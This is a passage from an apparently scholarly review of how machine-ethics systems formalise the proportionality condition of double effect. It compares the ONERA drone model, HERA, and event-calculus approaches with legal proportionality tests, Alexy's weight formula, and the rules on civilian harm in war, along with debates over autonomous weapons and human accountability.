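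Each-for-one handles these extremes correctly and does not let a trivial harm excuse a grave one. Its weakness is that a single good can justify any number of separate harms, because the program compares each harm with the good individually and never adds the harms together. If a bystander diverts a trolley away from one person and onto five others, the modeller may list the five deaths as five facts. If one death is proportional to saving one equal life, every death then passes. Bonnemains and colleagues avoid this in the trolley cases by treating the five people as a single fact, but the criterion does not require this grouping.

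The researchers suggest that a program could also require both criteria. The sticky fingers would then no longer justify the killing, because it would still fail each-for-one. But requiring both would not protect the five people on the track, because the one person's survival needs only one proportional harm to satisfy one-for-each, and any of the five deaths meets that requirement.

The logic program of Berreby and colleagues also compares effects in pairs, but more strictly. It forbids an action if at least one bad event it causes involves more people than at least one good event it causes, with similar rules for events it prevents. Like one-for-each, this rule can penalise an extra good. An action passes the rule if it kills two people in one event and saves five in another, but fails if it also saves one more person in a separate event, because two is more than one. Because the rule never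 adds up events, an action that causes ten accidents, each killing one person, passes if it saves five people in a single event.

### The final verdict on the drone

Bonnemains and colleagues combine their three rules into one formula. A decision d with effect s is acceptable under double effect if

DecisionNature(d) ≥ neutral
∧ ∀fₙ ∈ Negative(s), ∄fₚ ∈ Positive(s): fₙ ⊢ Ffₚ
∧ Negative(s) is proportional to Positive(s)

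For the drone dilemma, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the loss of the drone, the failure of the mission and the threat to the factory are each proportional to the safety of the civilians. They also assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to the safety of the factory, but not to the survival of the drone.

The drone's decision to shield the civilians meets the proportionality rule under both criteria, because there is only one good and all three harms are proportional to it. The decision is still unacceptable because, in the model, the drone's destruction is a means of saving the civilians.

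Continuing the drone's mission results in one harm and three goods. The harm to the civilians is proportional to one of the goods, the safety of the factory, so the decision to continue passes each-for-one. It fails one-for-each, which also requires the harm to be proportional to the drone's survival, because the harm is not proportional to that good. The paper compares these results with those of two other ethical frameworks.

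| Decision | Utilitarian, humans ranked above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the civilians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable under each-for-one, unacceptable under one-for-each |

The utilitarian framework and double effect with each-for-one rank the drone's two decisions in opposite orders. With one-for-each, double effect leaves the drone with no acceptable decision. The deontological judgment depends only on the nature of the decision, and the researchers rated both decisions as good.

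Under one-for-each, the decision fails because the drone survives, which should count slightly in the decision's favour, and not because of any concern for the civilians. If the factory's safety were the only good, the decision would pass. It would also pass if destroying the launcher scorched some grass nearby, because that small harm would be proportional to all three goods. Each-for-one is more defensible here, but its verdict depends on a single assumption about the civilians and the factory. The fact "humans harmed" does not specify whether one person has a cut hand or fifty people are dead.

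### Ranking one field above another

The utilitarian column requires a way to compare facts of different kinds. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that one can count people and put a price on a factory, but this does not make the numbers comparable. They therefore assign each fact to a *field* and rank the fields. The safety of the civilians belongs to the human field, and the drone, the mission and the factory belong to the field of goods.

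If the human field ranks above the field of goods, any benefit to humans is preferable to any benefit in goods, and any loss of goods is preferable to any harm to humans. In the drone dilemma, shielding the civilians therefore has both the better good effect and the lesser bad effect. The utilitarian framework requires both, so this decision is acceptable under it and the other is not. Without the ranking, neither the good effects nor the bad effects can be compared, and both decisions are undetermined.

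The researchers recognize that this can produce questionable results, because a fact in the higher field always takes precedence "whatever the magnitude of facts". A bruised elbow, for example, would outweigh the loss of a city's power station. Moving the power station into the human field because people depend on it would also justify moving the ammunition factory, since people depend on that too, at least in a war, and the ranking would then no longer settle the case it was meant for.

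The article's prose describes the ranking as a fallback for facts the program cannot compare directly, but the printed rule does not include this restriction. If someone entered a direct preference for saving the power station over avoiding the bruise, the rule would also generate the opposite preference, and the model does not allow two facts each to be preferable to the other. A program would need an explicit instruction that direct comparisons take priority.

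The ranking also fits poorly with the double-effect verdict. It puts the civilians above the factory, yet the proportionality relation counts harm to them as proportionate to the factory's safety. The two relations do not formally contradict each other, because the model has no rule connecting them, and "close" importance allows some leeway. But if proportionality strictly followed the ranking of fields, continuing the mission would fail under each-for-one as well, and neither decision would be acceptable under double effect.

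More recent systems also use fixed rankings. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software for running language-model agents, with an experimental component that sorts norms into 14 levels. Ethical norms are at the top, followed by legal, professional and safety norms, with aesthetic norms at the bottom. Each norm is also labelled as required, something the agent ought to do, or indifferent, which gives the program some information about strength as well as rank. But three labels measure magnitude only coarsely, and a small ethical consideration could outrank a large safety risk unless other rules prevented it.

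### Counting people and adding utilities

The other formalisations represent magnitude with numbers, and the simplest counts people. In the program by Berreby and colleagues, the weight of an event is the number of people involved in it, so diverting the trolley is impermissible if there are five people on the side track and one on the main track. Bonnemains and colleagues object that this kind of proportionality considers only numbers. The objection is fair, because the program classes an event as undesirable if it violates a right, whether to property or to life, so stealing a coat from each of six people at once would outweigh saving five lives.

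Lindner and colleagues let the modeller choose a utility for each consequence, so a death can count for more than a coat. Their proportionality condition requires the utilities of an action's direct consequences to sum to more than zero. Throwing the switch causes one death (−1) and prevents five (+5), for a total of +4. Direct consequences are those for which the action is a but-for cause. In the boat case, the throw is not a but-for cause of the biggest person's death, so the sum excludes that death and comes to +3. The utilitarian principle in the same software includes it, for a total of +2.

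Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set their threshold for net utility, γ, at 0.5 in the simulations. In their informal statement of double effect, the benefits must outweigh the harm "by a significant amount". The ONERA relation instead allows a harm whose importance is close to that of the good, possibly even a slightly greater harm. The difference matters when the harm and the good are nearly equal, as when a bystander can divert a trolley from one person onto another.

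| Formalisation | Requirement | Kill one to save five | Kill one to save one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONERA | Harm of lower or close importance | Passes | Passes, if equal lives are close in importance |
| Berreby and colleagues | No bad event involves more people than a good one | Passes | Passes |
| Lindner and colleagues | Sum above 0 | +4, passes | 0, fails |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, compared with inaction | Net utility above 0.5 | +4, passes | 0, fails |

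Mangan's wording does not settle the last column. If a "proportionately grave reason" only has to be as grave as the harm, saving an equal life is enough. But if someone has to justify choosing a new victim, saving an equal life gives them little reason to act.

Adding utilities avoids the main faults of the ONERA criteria. Ten separate deaths add up to −10 however the modeller groups them, and an extra good can only raise the total. But every harm and good must then have a place on one scale. Lindner and colleagues give −1 both to a person's death in the trolley case and to Mr Smith's false belief in the lying robot case. This causes no problem in separate models, but in a single model it would make two false beliefs worse than one death. A modeller who wants one robot to handle both situations has to set the numbers with all the possible comparisons in mind.

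### What counts as a gain

A further difficulty arises even when only human lives are being compared. The five people on the main track are alive both before and after the bystander throws the switch, so they have gained nothing compared with the past. Their survival is a gain only compared with what would have happened if the bystander had done nothing.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold condition shows why the choice of baseline matters. For an action at time t and a time horizon H, the printed condition is

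Σ from y = t + 1 to H of [ Σ μ(f, y) over facts the action initiates − Σ μ(f, y) over facts it terminates ] > γ

Here μ is the utility function, which in the simulations is −1 if the fact is that somebody is dead and 0 for every other fact. Throwing the switch initiates one such fact, the death of the person on the side track. It terminates none, because the two people on the main track were never dead. The expression in brackets is therefore −1 at each moment and adds up to −10 over ten moments, below the threshold of 0.5.

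The total is still too low if we assume that the trolley causes the death and the switch only changes the trolley's path. The death is then not among the facts that the action initiates, and the total rises only to 0. With these utilities, an action can get a positive total only by terminating somebody's death, which means bringing a dead person back to life.

Giving a positive utility to being alive would lower the total further, because the action terminates the third person's life but does not initiate the survival of the two people, who are already alive.

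Yet only the condition on means separated the switch and footbridge cases in the simulations, so both actions must have passed the threshold. The program probably compared the futures with and without the action. The researchers simulated both for each case, and write that these simulations help to compute the proportionality condition. Two people die without the action and one dies with it, so the net utility is −1 − (−2) = +1 at each moment. This passes the threshold, but the printed formula describes a different calculation. The condition on good intentions needs the same correction, since it also checks for a bad fact that the action terminates.

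Even under the corrected condition, a longer time horizon makes the threshold easier to pass when a benefit lasts, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of double effect. For example, a net benefit of 0.1 per moment fails over four moments, when it totals 0.4, but passes over ten, when it totals 1.0. With an infinite horizon, any constant net benefit passes, however small. A modeller who wants the threshold to mean "a significant amount" would have to adjust it to the horizon or use an average.

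HERA reaches +4 in the switch case by giving positive utilities to deaths that do not occur, +5 for the five and +1 for the one. These values alone would reward an agent for every disaster that does not happen. The but-for test prevents this because it counts only the deaths that the action averts. (The printed definition of a direct consequence covers only variables, such as "the five die", and not their negations. Read literally, it would give throwing the switch a total of −1. The worked example makes sense only if negations count too.) Berreby and colleagues also define saving by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so an action prevents a crash only if the crash's other preconditions were in place.

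The ONERA model does not compare a decision's outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a signalman is about to stop the trolley safely, but the bystander diverts it and kills the person on the side track. The five survive, as they would have anyway. If the modeller includes their survival among the facts, the bystander's decision has one death as its harm and five living people as its good. The model accepts the decision, although the death saves no one.

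The ONERA researchers include only facts that the decision changes, which gives some protection. The five survive whatever the bystander does, so a careful modeller would leave out their survival. The diversion then has a harm and no good, so each-for-one rejects it, but one-for-each accepts it for the reason given earlier.

Comparing the act with "what would otherwise have happened" still leaves open which alternative to use. If a burglar planned to rob ten houses but robs only one, he has spared nine households compared with his plan, and a program that used the plan as its baseline would count this in his favour. The baseline should presumably be what happens if he does nothing. That is easy to define for a burglar, but for a drone already flying towards a target, doing nothing could mean staying on course, hovering or turning back, and each would give a different set of gains and losses.

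### Harms and goods without a common scale

All the sums require a number for each harm and each good. Some philosophers think this is impossible in principle, because certain values are incommensurable. Joseph Raz gives a standard argument for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he imagines someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. But a slightly higher salary at the law firm does not make law the better choice, so the careers were not equally good.

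By the same argument, some judgements of proportionality cannot be represented by assigning numbers to harms and goods. Suppose a military commander can protect an ancient bridge only by an action that will break a soldier's leg, and she judges neither the bridge nor the leg to be more important. She then learns that the action would also save a small carving on the bridge. This makes the good slightly greater, but she may still be unable to say that it outweighs the injury. If neither the bridge nor the leg has the higher number, their numbers are equal. The bridge with the carving must then have a higher number than the leg, but she does not accept that saving both outweighs the injury.

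In HERA, the total for saving the bridge would be exactly zero, so the action would fail. The carving would raise the total slightly above zero and the action would pass, although on Raz's view such a small change should make no difference.

Raz adds that refusing to compare some goods can be part of valuing them properly. Someone who would name a price for abandoning a friend does not understand friendship. This suggests that a robot's table of utilities could misrepresent people's values even if it predicted all their choices.

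Ruth Chang accepts that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter, so a composer can be compared with a painter. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that such a small improvement cannot turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and calls the relation between them being "on a par".

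The claim about small improvements is the weak point. It resembles the reasoning that led from an importance of 1 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and a critic can say that comparability fades gradually along the series. But if Chang is right, parity is a good interpretation of "close" in the ONERA relation. It also gives another reason to drop the transitivity axiom, because Mozart may be on a par with both Michelangelo and a painter noticeably less creative than Michelangelo, even though the two painters are not on a par with each other.

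Other philosophers think that the careers have a definite order and that people don't know it. *Value, Comparability, and Choice* (1997), by Donald Regan, defends the view that all values are comparable. On this view, the commander is uncertain about the numbers, and a program could represent her uncertainty with probabilities. Lindner and colleagues do something similar for a robot that doesn't know whether people value cakes. The robot starts with several models that give cakes different utilities, and changes its confidence in each model when it sees somebody praise or condemn a cake. But the method assumes that one of the models is correct, which Raz would deny for the bridge and the leg.

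John Broome offers another explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), arguing that "better than" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. There may then be no fact about whether the bridge is more important than the leg, although each reasonable way of making the term precise would give an answer. A program could apply this by repeating the calculation with every reasonable set of weights, returning the verdict if it is always the same and "undetermined" otherwise.

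A more practical objection is that people compare values that seem to lack a common scale all the time. Governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, and commanders decide which buildings to protect. Raz can reply that making a choice does not show that one option was better. Choosing to become a clarinettist rather than a lawyer, for example, does not show that music is worth more than law. Even so, a robot cannot simply stop whenever two values lack a common scale, because stopping is also a decision with effects.

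The ONERA group introduced fields for facts that are hard to compare, but ranking the fields does not solve the problem of comparing them. A strict ranking of humans above goods treats any harm to a human as worse than any loss of goods. Chang points out that a trivial example of one value can be clearly less important than an outstanding example of another, even when the two values have no common unit. For example, hardly anyone would sacrifice a cathedral to prevent a bruise. The strict ranking gives the wrong answer in this easy case and an unjustified one in hard cases.

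HERA's Pareto principle needs no common scale because it does not trade one consequence against another, but it rarely decides between options. In the switch case, each option harms somebody the other would spare, so the principle permits both.

The ONERA relation suits incommensurable values better than a sum does, because it does not have to rank every pair of facts. The modeller can leave the bridge and the leg uncompared. However, the double-effect rule requires the harm to be proportional to the good. If the comparison is missing, the requirement fails, and a program that treats every failed rule as a violation will reject the action just as if the harm were far too great. The model has a third verdict, "undetermined", but its double-effect formula does not specify when to use it. One solution would be to record "proportional", "not proportional" and "no comparison" separately, and to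 return "undetermined" in the last case. The model already includes some explicit negative comparisons, such as the one between five deaths and one person's survival.

Incommensurability also exposes an ambiguity in the condition. A "proportionately grave reason" could mean a good that is at least as important as the harm, or a good that the harm does not outweigh. If every harm and good has a number, the two readings are equivalent. If the bridge and the leg have no common scale, neither is at least as important as the other, so the first reading forbids the commander's action and the second permits it. The choice between the readings depends on who should bear the burden of justification when the harm and the good cannot be ranked. Because double effect is a principle about causing harm to others, there is a good case for placing that burden on the agent.

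## Proportionality as weighing in law and war

Courts also have to weigh harms and goods of different kinds, for example when a law restricts tobacco companies to protect public health. They do it in stages, and only the last stage involves weighing. Prussian administrative courts developed a test of proportionality in the late nineteenth century to limit the discretion of the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to statutes that restrict basic rights. In European Union law the test usually has four stages:

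1. Legitimate aim: the measure pursues an aim that the law allows.
2. Suitability: the measure helps to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim.
4. Balancing: the restriction is reasonable, given the competing interests.

The last stage resembles the proportion condition of double effect. The formal versions of double effect have no counterpart to the necessity stage, which compares the act with other things the agent could do.

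### Suitability and necessity

Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality*, defines both stages as comparisons between options. Suppose a measure α restricts a right in order to promote a goal. Let goal(x) be the extent to which option x achieves the goal, and right(x) the extent to which it leaves the right intact. The sign ∅ stands for doing nothing and letting events take their course. In simplified notation:

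- α is suitable if goal(α) > goal(∅).
- α is necessary if it is suitable and there is no available β such that goal(β) ≥ goal(α) and right(β) > right(α).

If a bystander diverts a trolley and kills one person when a signalman was about to stop it safely, the diversion achieves nothing that inaction would not. The suitability requirement therefore excludes the diversion, although the ONERA model can accept it.

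To see what necessity adds, suppose the switch case has two side tracks, with one person on the left track and nobody on the right.

| Option | The five | The one person |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Die | Lives |
| Divert left | Live | Dies |
| Divert right | Live | Lives |

Diverting left is wrong because diverting right would save the same five people and kill nobody, and the necessity condition forbids it for this reason. But diverting left satisfies all four of Mangan's conditions, as throwing the switch does in the ordinary case, and the ONERA and HERA versions of double effect permit it. Some verbal versions of double effect include a requirement similar to the necessity condition. HERA also has a separate Pareto principle that would forbid diverting left, so a modeller could require an act to satisfy both double effect and the Pareto principle.

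Sartor points out that an unnecessary measure is Pareto-inferior to some alternative, and an unsuitable one is Pareto-inferior to doing nothing. In his example, copyright is extended from seventy to ninety years after the author's death. If the longer term makes knowledge less accessible and gives authors no extra incentive, it is worse in one respect and better in none. This conclusion doesn't require weighing knowledge against creative work. The suitability and necessity tests both compare options on one value at a time, so they avoid the problem of incommensurable values.

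But the necessity condition is easy to satisfy. When more than two values are at stake, Sartor counts a harsher measure as unnecessary only if a gentler alternative is no worse on any of the other values. A gentler measure that costs slightly more public money or achieves slightly less of the aim therefore does not make the harsher one unnecessary.

Sartor's discussion of DNA records suggests a remedy. Suppose the police can store suspects' DNA indefinitely, store it for a short time, or not store it. The numbers here are illustrative.

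| Option | Security | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep indefinitely | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Keep for a short time | +9 | −1 | +8 |
| Do not store | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the data indefinitely counts as necessary because the short period gives slightly less security. It also passes an ordinary balancing test because its total is above zero. Sartor describes a stricter balancing test, which a measure fails if some alternative is better both for the right and overall. Keeping the data indefinitely fails this test because the short period is better for privacy and has a higher total.

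He worries that a court could use the stricter test to strike down almost any law by imagining a slightly better one, and suggests that courts should intervene only if the legislature made an unreasonable mistake given the evidence it had. This concern is mainly about the division of power between courts and legislatures, so it matters less for a machine that checks a list of its own options before acting. The machine will still miss any option left off the list.

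### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised the best-known formula for the balancing stage. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His full formula for two principles i and j is

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

- Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with principle i. Iⱼ is how seriously principle j would suffer without the measure.
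- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the principles, apart from the case. The right to life, for instance, weighs more than the general freedom to act as one likes.
- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.

Interference can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and abstract weights use the same three values. Reliability is 1 for assumptions that are certain, 1/2 for plausible ones and 1/4 for those that are merely not evidently false. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1, and principle j if it is below 1.

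In a German case about health warnings on tobacco products, the Constitutional Court judged that the warnings interfered lightly with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession and that the health risks of smoking were serious. If the other factors are equal, they cancel out, and the ratio of the light interference to the serious risks is 1/4. Health prevails, so the state may require the warnings.

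Alexy's second example includes a tie. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with freedom of expression. The first insult appeared among other joke surnames (the federal president was a "born Citizen"), and the Constitutional Court considered it at most a moderate attack on the officer's personality. The result is at least 4/2 = 2, so freedom of expression prevails. The court considered the second insult a serious humiliation, which gives a tie at 4/4 = 1.

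Alexy explains that balancing does not determine a result when the two sides tie. A tie leaves room for discretion, which he thinks matters greatly for the division of power between constitutional courts and legislatures. In the *Titanic* case, the Constitutional Court found no flaw in the lower court's balancing for the second insult and upheld it.

A program needs its own rule for ties. When the weighing ends in a tie, HERA forbids the act and the ONERA relation accepts it, so both decide the outcome in advance. On Alexy's interpretation, a robot should instead report that the weighing has not settled the matter, and somebody has to decide who then has the discretion to choose.

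One can also work backwards through the formula to infer a value that a court did not state. In a case about the prohibition of cannabis, the Constitutional Court upheld the law but described the legislature's factual assumptions as only "maintainable", which gives a reliability of 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator is at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. The interference with liberty was certain, so its reliability is 1. The law could be constitutional only if the interference was no more than moderate, because a serious one would have given 4/2 = 2. A program could use the same calculation to check whether a judge's stated assessments are compatible with the verdict.

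*法律权衡方法的形式理性* (Xu, 2024), an article on the formal rationality of legal balancing, tests the formula on choices between more than two options. Xu expands the tobacco case to include a total ban, health warnings and no restriction, and compares two options at a time. For each pair, the formula uses the harm to each principle under the option that satisfies that principle less.

| Comparison | Loss to health | Loss to producers' freedom | Ratio | Better option |
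|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or warnings | 2, from warnings only | 4, from the ban | 1/2 | Warnings |
| Warnings or no restriction | 4, from no restriction | 2, from warnings | 2 | Warnings |
| Ban or no restriction | 4, from no restriction | 4, from the ban | 1 | Tie |

Warnings beat both alternatives, but Xu proves that the formula cannot always rank three options. Suppose that one principle ranks option A above B and C, which it ranks equally, while the other ranks C above B and B above A. Weighing may then tie A with both B and C. Yet C is better than B, because the only principle that distinguishes them ranks C higher. Xu considers this result paradoxical and no guide to a rational choice.

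It is paradoxical if a tie means two options are equally good. If a tie only means that the law leaves the choice open, as Alexy thinks, the program can reject B and leave a person to choose between A and C. But it must not infer further rankings by treating ties as equalities.

### Arbitrary numbers

Critics object that the values 1, 2 and 4 for light, moderate and serious are arbitrary, and that Alexy could have chosen 1, 10 and 15 instead. The choice makes no difference if the two sides differ only in the seriousness of the interference, because the more serious interference always has the higher number. It can matter when the formula multiplies several factors. For example, compare a light interference with a principle of high abstract weight to a moderate interference with a principle of moderate weight. With Alexy's values, both products are 4 and the sides are tied. With the alternative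 values, the products are 15 and 100, so the moderate interference outweighs the light one.

| Light, moderate, serious | First side | Second side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | First side prevails |
| 1, 10, 15 | 1 × 15 = 15 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Second side prevails |

The judge's verbal assessments are the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the numbers assigned to the words. A program should therefore repeat the calculation with several scales and report whether the verdict changes.

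Alexy thinks constitutional law allows only rough grades. He uses numbers to illustrate the structure of an argument whose real premises are judgements, not to measure anything precisely. He allows nine grades, from very light to very serious, but finds that dividing each grade again would produce phrases nobody could understand, such as "seriously slightly moderate". He doubles the value at each grade because he believes that rights become disproportionately stronger as the interference gets worse. On this scale, a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256, whereas subtracting equally spaced grades would give only 8. His reason supports a steeply rising scale, but doubling is only one of many such scales.

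A broader complaint is that balancing is irrational whatever numbers one uses. Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for it, and Justice Antonin Scalia compared it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy replies that courts compare how important the interests are from the point of view of the constitution, and give reasons for their assessments. The American scholar Alexander Aleinikoff thought the difficulty lies in finding the common scale, and Alexy's answer assumes that the constitution provides one. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, agrees with Niels Petersen that the criticism has practical force only if its critics have a better method.

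Červínek (2020), in *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality*, finds Alexy's verbal rule too simple because it includes only the intensity of interference. The paper also finds the formula too arithmetical, yet still unable to capture the complexity of conflicts between rights. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory only partly describes the German court's decisions and is a poor fit for those that strike down statutes, so a flaw in the formula is not necessarily a flaw in proportionality. The legal philosopher David Duarte proposed a "positivist" replacement for the formula. *Una vez más* defends this replacement, accepting the laws of balancing but criticising Alexy's mathematical expression of them. Silva Sampaio (2026), in *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, argues that the replacement also has serious conceptual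 difficulties, and proposes a model based on reasons.

### Magnitudes without numbers

Sartor offers another answer to the charge of false precision. People can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either. He cites experiments suggesting that even rats and pigeons can add, subtract and compare durations. He thinks people deal with gains and losses to their values in a similar way, using approximate quantities that still have to obey the laws of arithmetic.

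To assess a measure, one estimates how much it changes each value, as a share of the highest level that anyone could reasonably achieve. The benefit usually grows more slowly as the value approaches that maximum, so losing a tenth of one's privacy matters more when half of it has already gone than when nearly all of it is intact. One multiplies each change in benefit by the weight of the value and adds up the results. If the losses are greater than the gains, the measure is disproportionate. Sartor regards this comparison as a generalisation of Alexy's formula, although he assumes that each act has one known outcome and so does not need Alexy's factor for reliability.

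This explains how a more important value can be outweighed. Suppose liberty has twice the weight of security, and a measure reduces the benefit from liberty by a tenth but increases the benefit from security by three tenths. The loss is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the gain is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the measure passes. Sartor quotes the Israeli judge Aharon Barak, who said courts compare the marginal benefit to security with the marginal harm to the right, not security with liberty. A strict ranking of fields, like the one in the ONERA model, cannot represent this comparison of marginal effects.

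Sartor's argument shows that people can reason about quantities without writing down numbers, but not that liberty and security have a common scale, as the lengths of two lines do. He relies on experience to show that people can agree on approximate weights. A program could represent such agreement as ranges. If the loss is between 2 and 3 and the gain is between 4 and 6, the gain is greater whatever the true values are. But if the loss could be as high as 5, the ranges overlap and the program cannot determine which is greater.

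Sartor also considers the objection that people could get any verdict they liked by adjusting the inputs. He answers that earlier decisions limit them. If a court has held that a restriction of privacy was proportionate to a gain in security, a milder restriction that produces at least as much security should be proportionate too. Sartor (2018), in *A Quantitative Approach to Proportionality*, again treats consistency with precedents as a constraint. A program can easily check this kind of consistency without weights. But the privacy precedent does not settle a new case in which both the restriction and the gain are greater.

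### Excessive harm in war

The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict is closer to double effect. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about responsibility for civilian harm when people and AI systems fight together, draws on Neta Crawford's classification of collateral damage. One of her categories is "double effect/proportionality killing" that militaries accept as necessary.

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", injuries, or damage to civilian property if this harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A separate rule, distinction, forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the advantage. The terror bomber's attack is therefore illegal without any weighing of harm against advantage, while the tactical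 bomber's attack must still satisfy the rule of proportionality.

Article 57 adds a form of necessity. Attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and if several targets offer a "similar" military advantage, they must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. This is more demanding than Sartor's condition, because attackers may have to choose a target that offers slightly less advantage. It is also harder to program, because somebody has to decide how large a difference still counts as similar.

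Judging whether harm is "excessive" requires comparing dead and injured civilians with something like the capture of a bridge. The two have no common unit, and the value of the bridge depends on the commander's plans. It may be vital the day before an offensive and worthless a week later. The article also doesn't specify how much harm is too much for a given advantage. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher threshold for a war crime. The attacker must know that the harm would be "clearly" excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. A program would therefore need two thresholds, one for an unlawful attack and one for a criminal attack.

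In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal proposed judging proportionality by the standard of a reasonable military commander. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian deaths differently. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

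The standard specifies which information counts, and a program can follow that part by ignoring whatever came to light after the attack. But it does not specify how to weigh lives against military advantage. Two reasonable commanders can disagree, so a faithful formalisation would need a range of acceptable weights, and somebody would have to choose its limits.

Crawford objects that the law concentrates on individual responsibility and deliberate acts, while ordinary military operations regularly cause large-scale civilian harm. A program that checked each attack separately would have the same problem, because it could approve a thousand attacks without anyone considering whether the total harm was justified.

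### Whether software can make the judgement

Armed forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to harm. Having software compare that estimate with the military advantage is more controversial. The lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon could compare the estimate with limits that people had set cautiously in advance. Marco Sassòli, another lawyer, responded to similar proposals in 2014 by arguing that military advantage changes constantly with plans and events, so the machine would need continual updates.

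*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models' military decisions against the law on targeting, uses the "Non-combatant Casualty Value" from American military practice as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A fixed threshold is easy to program but does not express proportionality, because it ignores the strike's military advantage. With a threshold of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians would pass even if it destroyed only one empty truck, while a strike expected to kill eleven would fail even if it stopped a missile aimed at a city. The threshold is more useful for deciding which strikes need a senior officer's approval.

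The benchmark's legal framework interprets Article 57 as requiring humans to plan and decide attacks. The drafters presumably had people in mind, but the treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not mention machines. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) makes a more cautious claim about decision-support systems, that somebody has to consider their results in the current situation and weigh the detected threats against the risks of countermeasures, and that this will "usually" involve human control.

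Official statements focus more on responsibility than on calculation. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites this commitment and notes that each attack must satisfy the rule of proportionality and each new weapon needs a legal review before use. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also said that the legal duties belong to the people who fight, who cannot transfer them to a program. A 2023 US defence directive requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify that a person must approve each strike.

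*Warfare* (2026) reports that states still disagree on whether lethal autonomous weapons are permissible, but that any such weapon must comply with necessity, distinction and proportionality. It also discusses the argument that criminal law cannot deter a machine, because a machine has no guilty mind. One answer is to hold the operator responsible for deciding to use the weapon. But an operator who launches it hours before it finds a target has judged, at most, that its likely attacks will be proportionate, without weighing the particular attack it makes.

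These arguments give two separate reasons to involve a person. Programs may weigh badly, though better software could change that. Somebody must also answer for the decision, however accurate the program becomes.

The stages of the legal tests also differ in how much judgement they require.

| Part of the test | What a program can compute | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Whether the aim is on a list | The list |
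| Suitability | Whether the act does better than inaction | The causal model |
| Necessity | Whether a listed option is gentler and no less effective | The options and how each affects every value |
| Balancing | The ratio or sum, and whether other scales change it | The grades and weights |
| Precedent | Whether an earlier case settles this one | The description of both cases |
| Excessive harm in war | An estimate of civilian harm | The military advantage and the meaning of "excessive" |

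A program can therefore reject some acts without weighing values. If it finds that the right-hand track is empty, it can rule out diverting the trolley to the left without assigning a value to a life. But an act that is suitable and necessary may still do too much harm, so the program needs weights that a person has chosen before it can approve the act.

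## Plans, uncertain outcomes and the cost of computing

The tests described so far apply to single acts whose effects are known in advance. A working robot carries out long sequences of actions, and the results are rarely certain. Each of these differences makes it less clear what the conditions of double effect require, and judging whole plans can also take far longer.

### Judging a whole plan

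Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extend HERA's approach from single acts to plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) and its journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020). They point out that a utilitarian robot that judged every step separately could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later.

Their planning language describes the world with variables that may have more than two values. For instance, the tram can be at the start, on the left track or on the right track. A fact is a variable paired with one of its values. An action's effects can depend on the circumstances. The language also includes outside events, which happen at set times whatever the agent does. The modeller assigns a utility to each of the agent's actions and to each fact, and the value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts in its final state.

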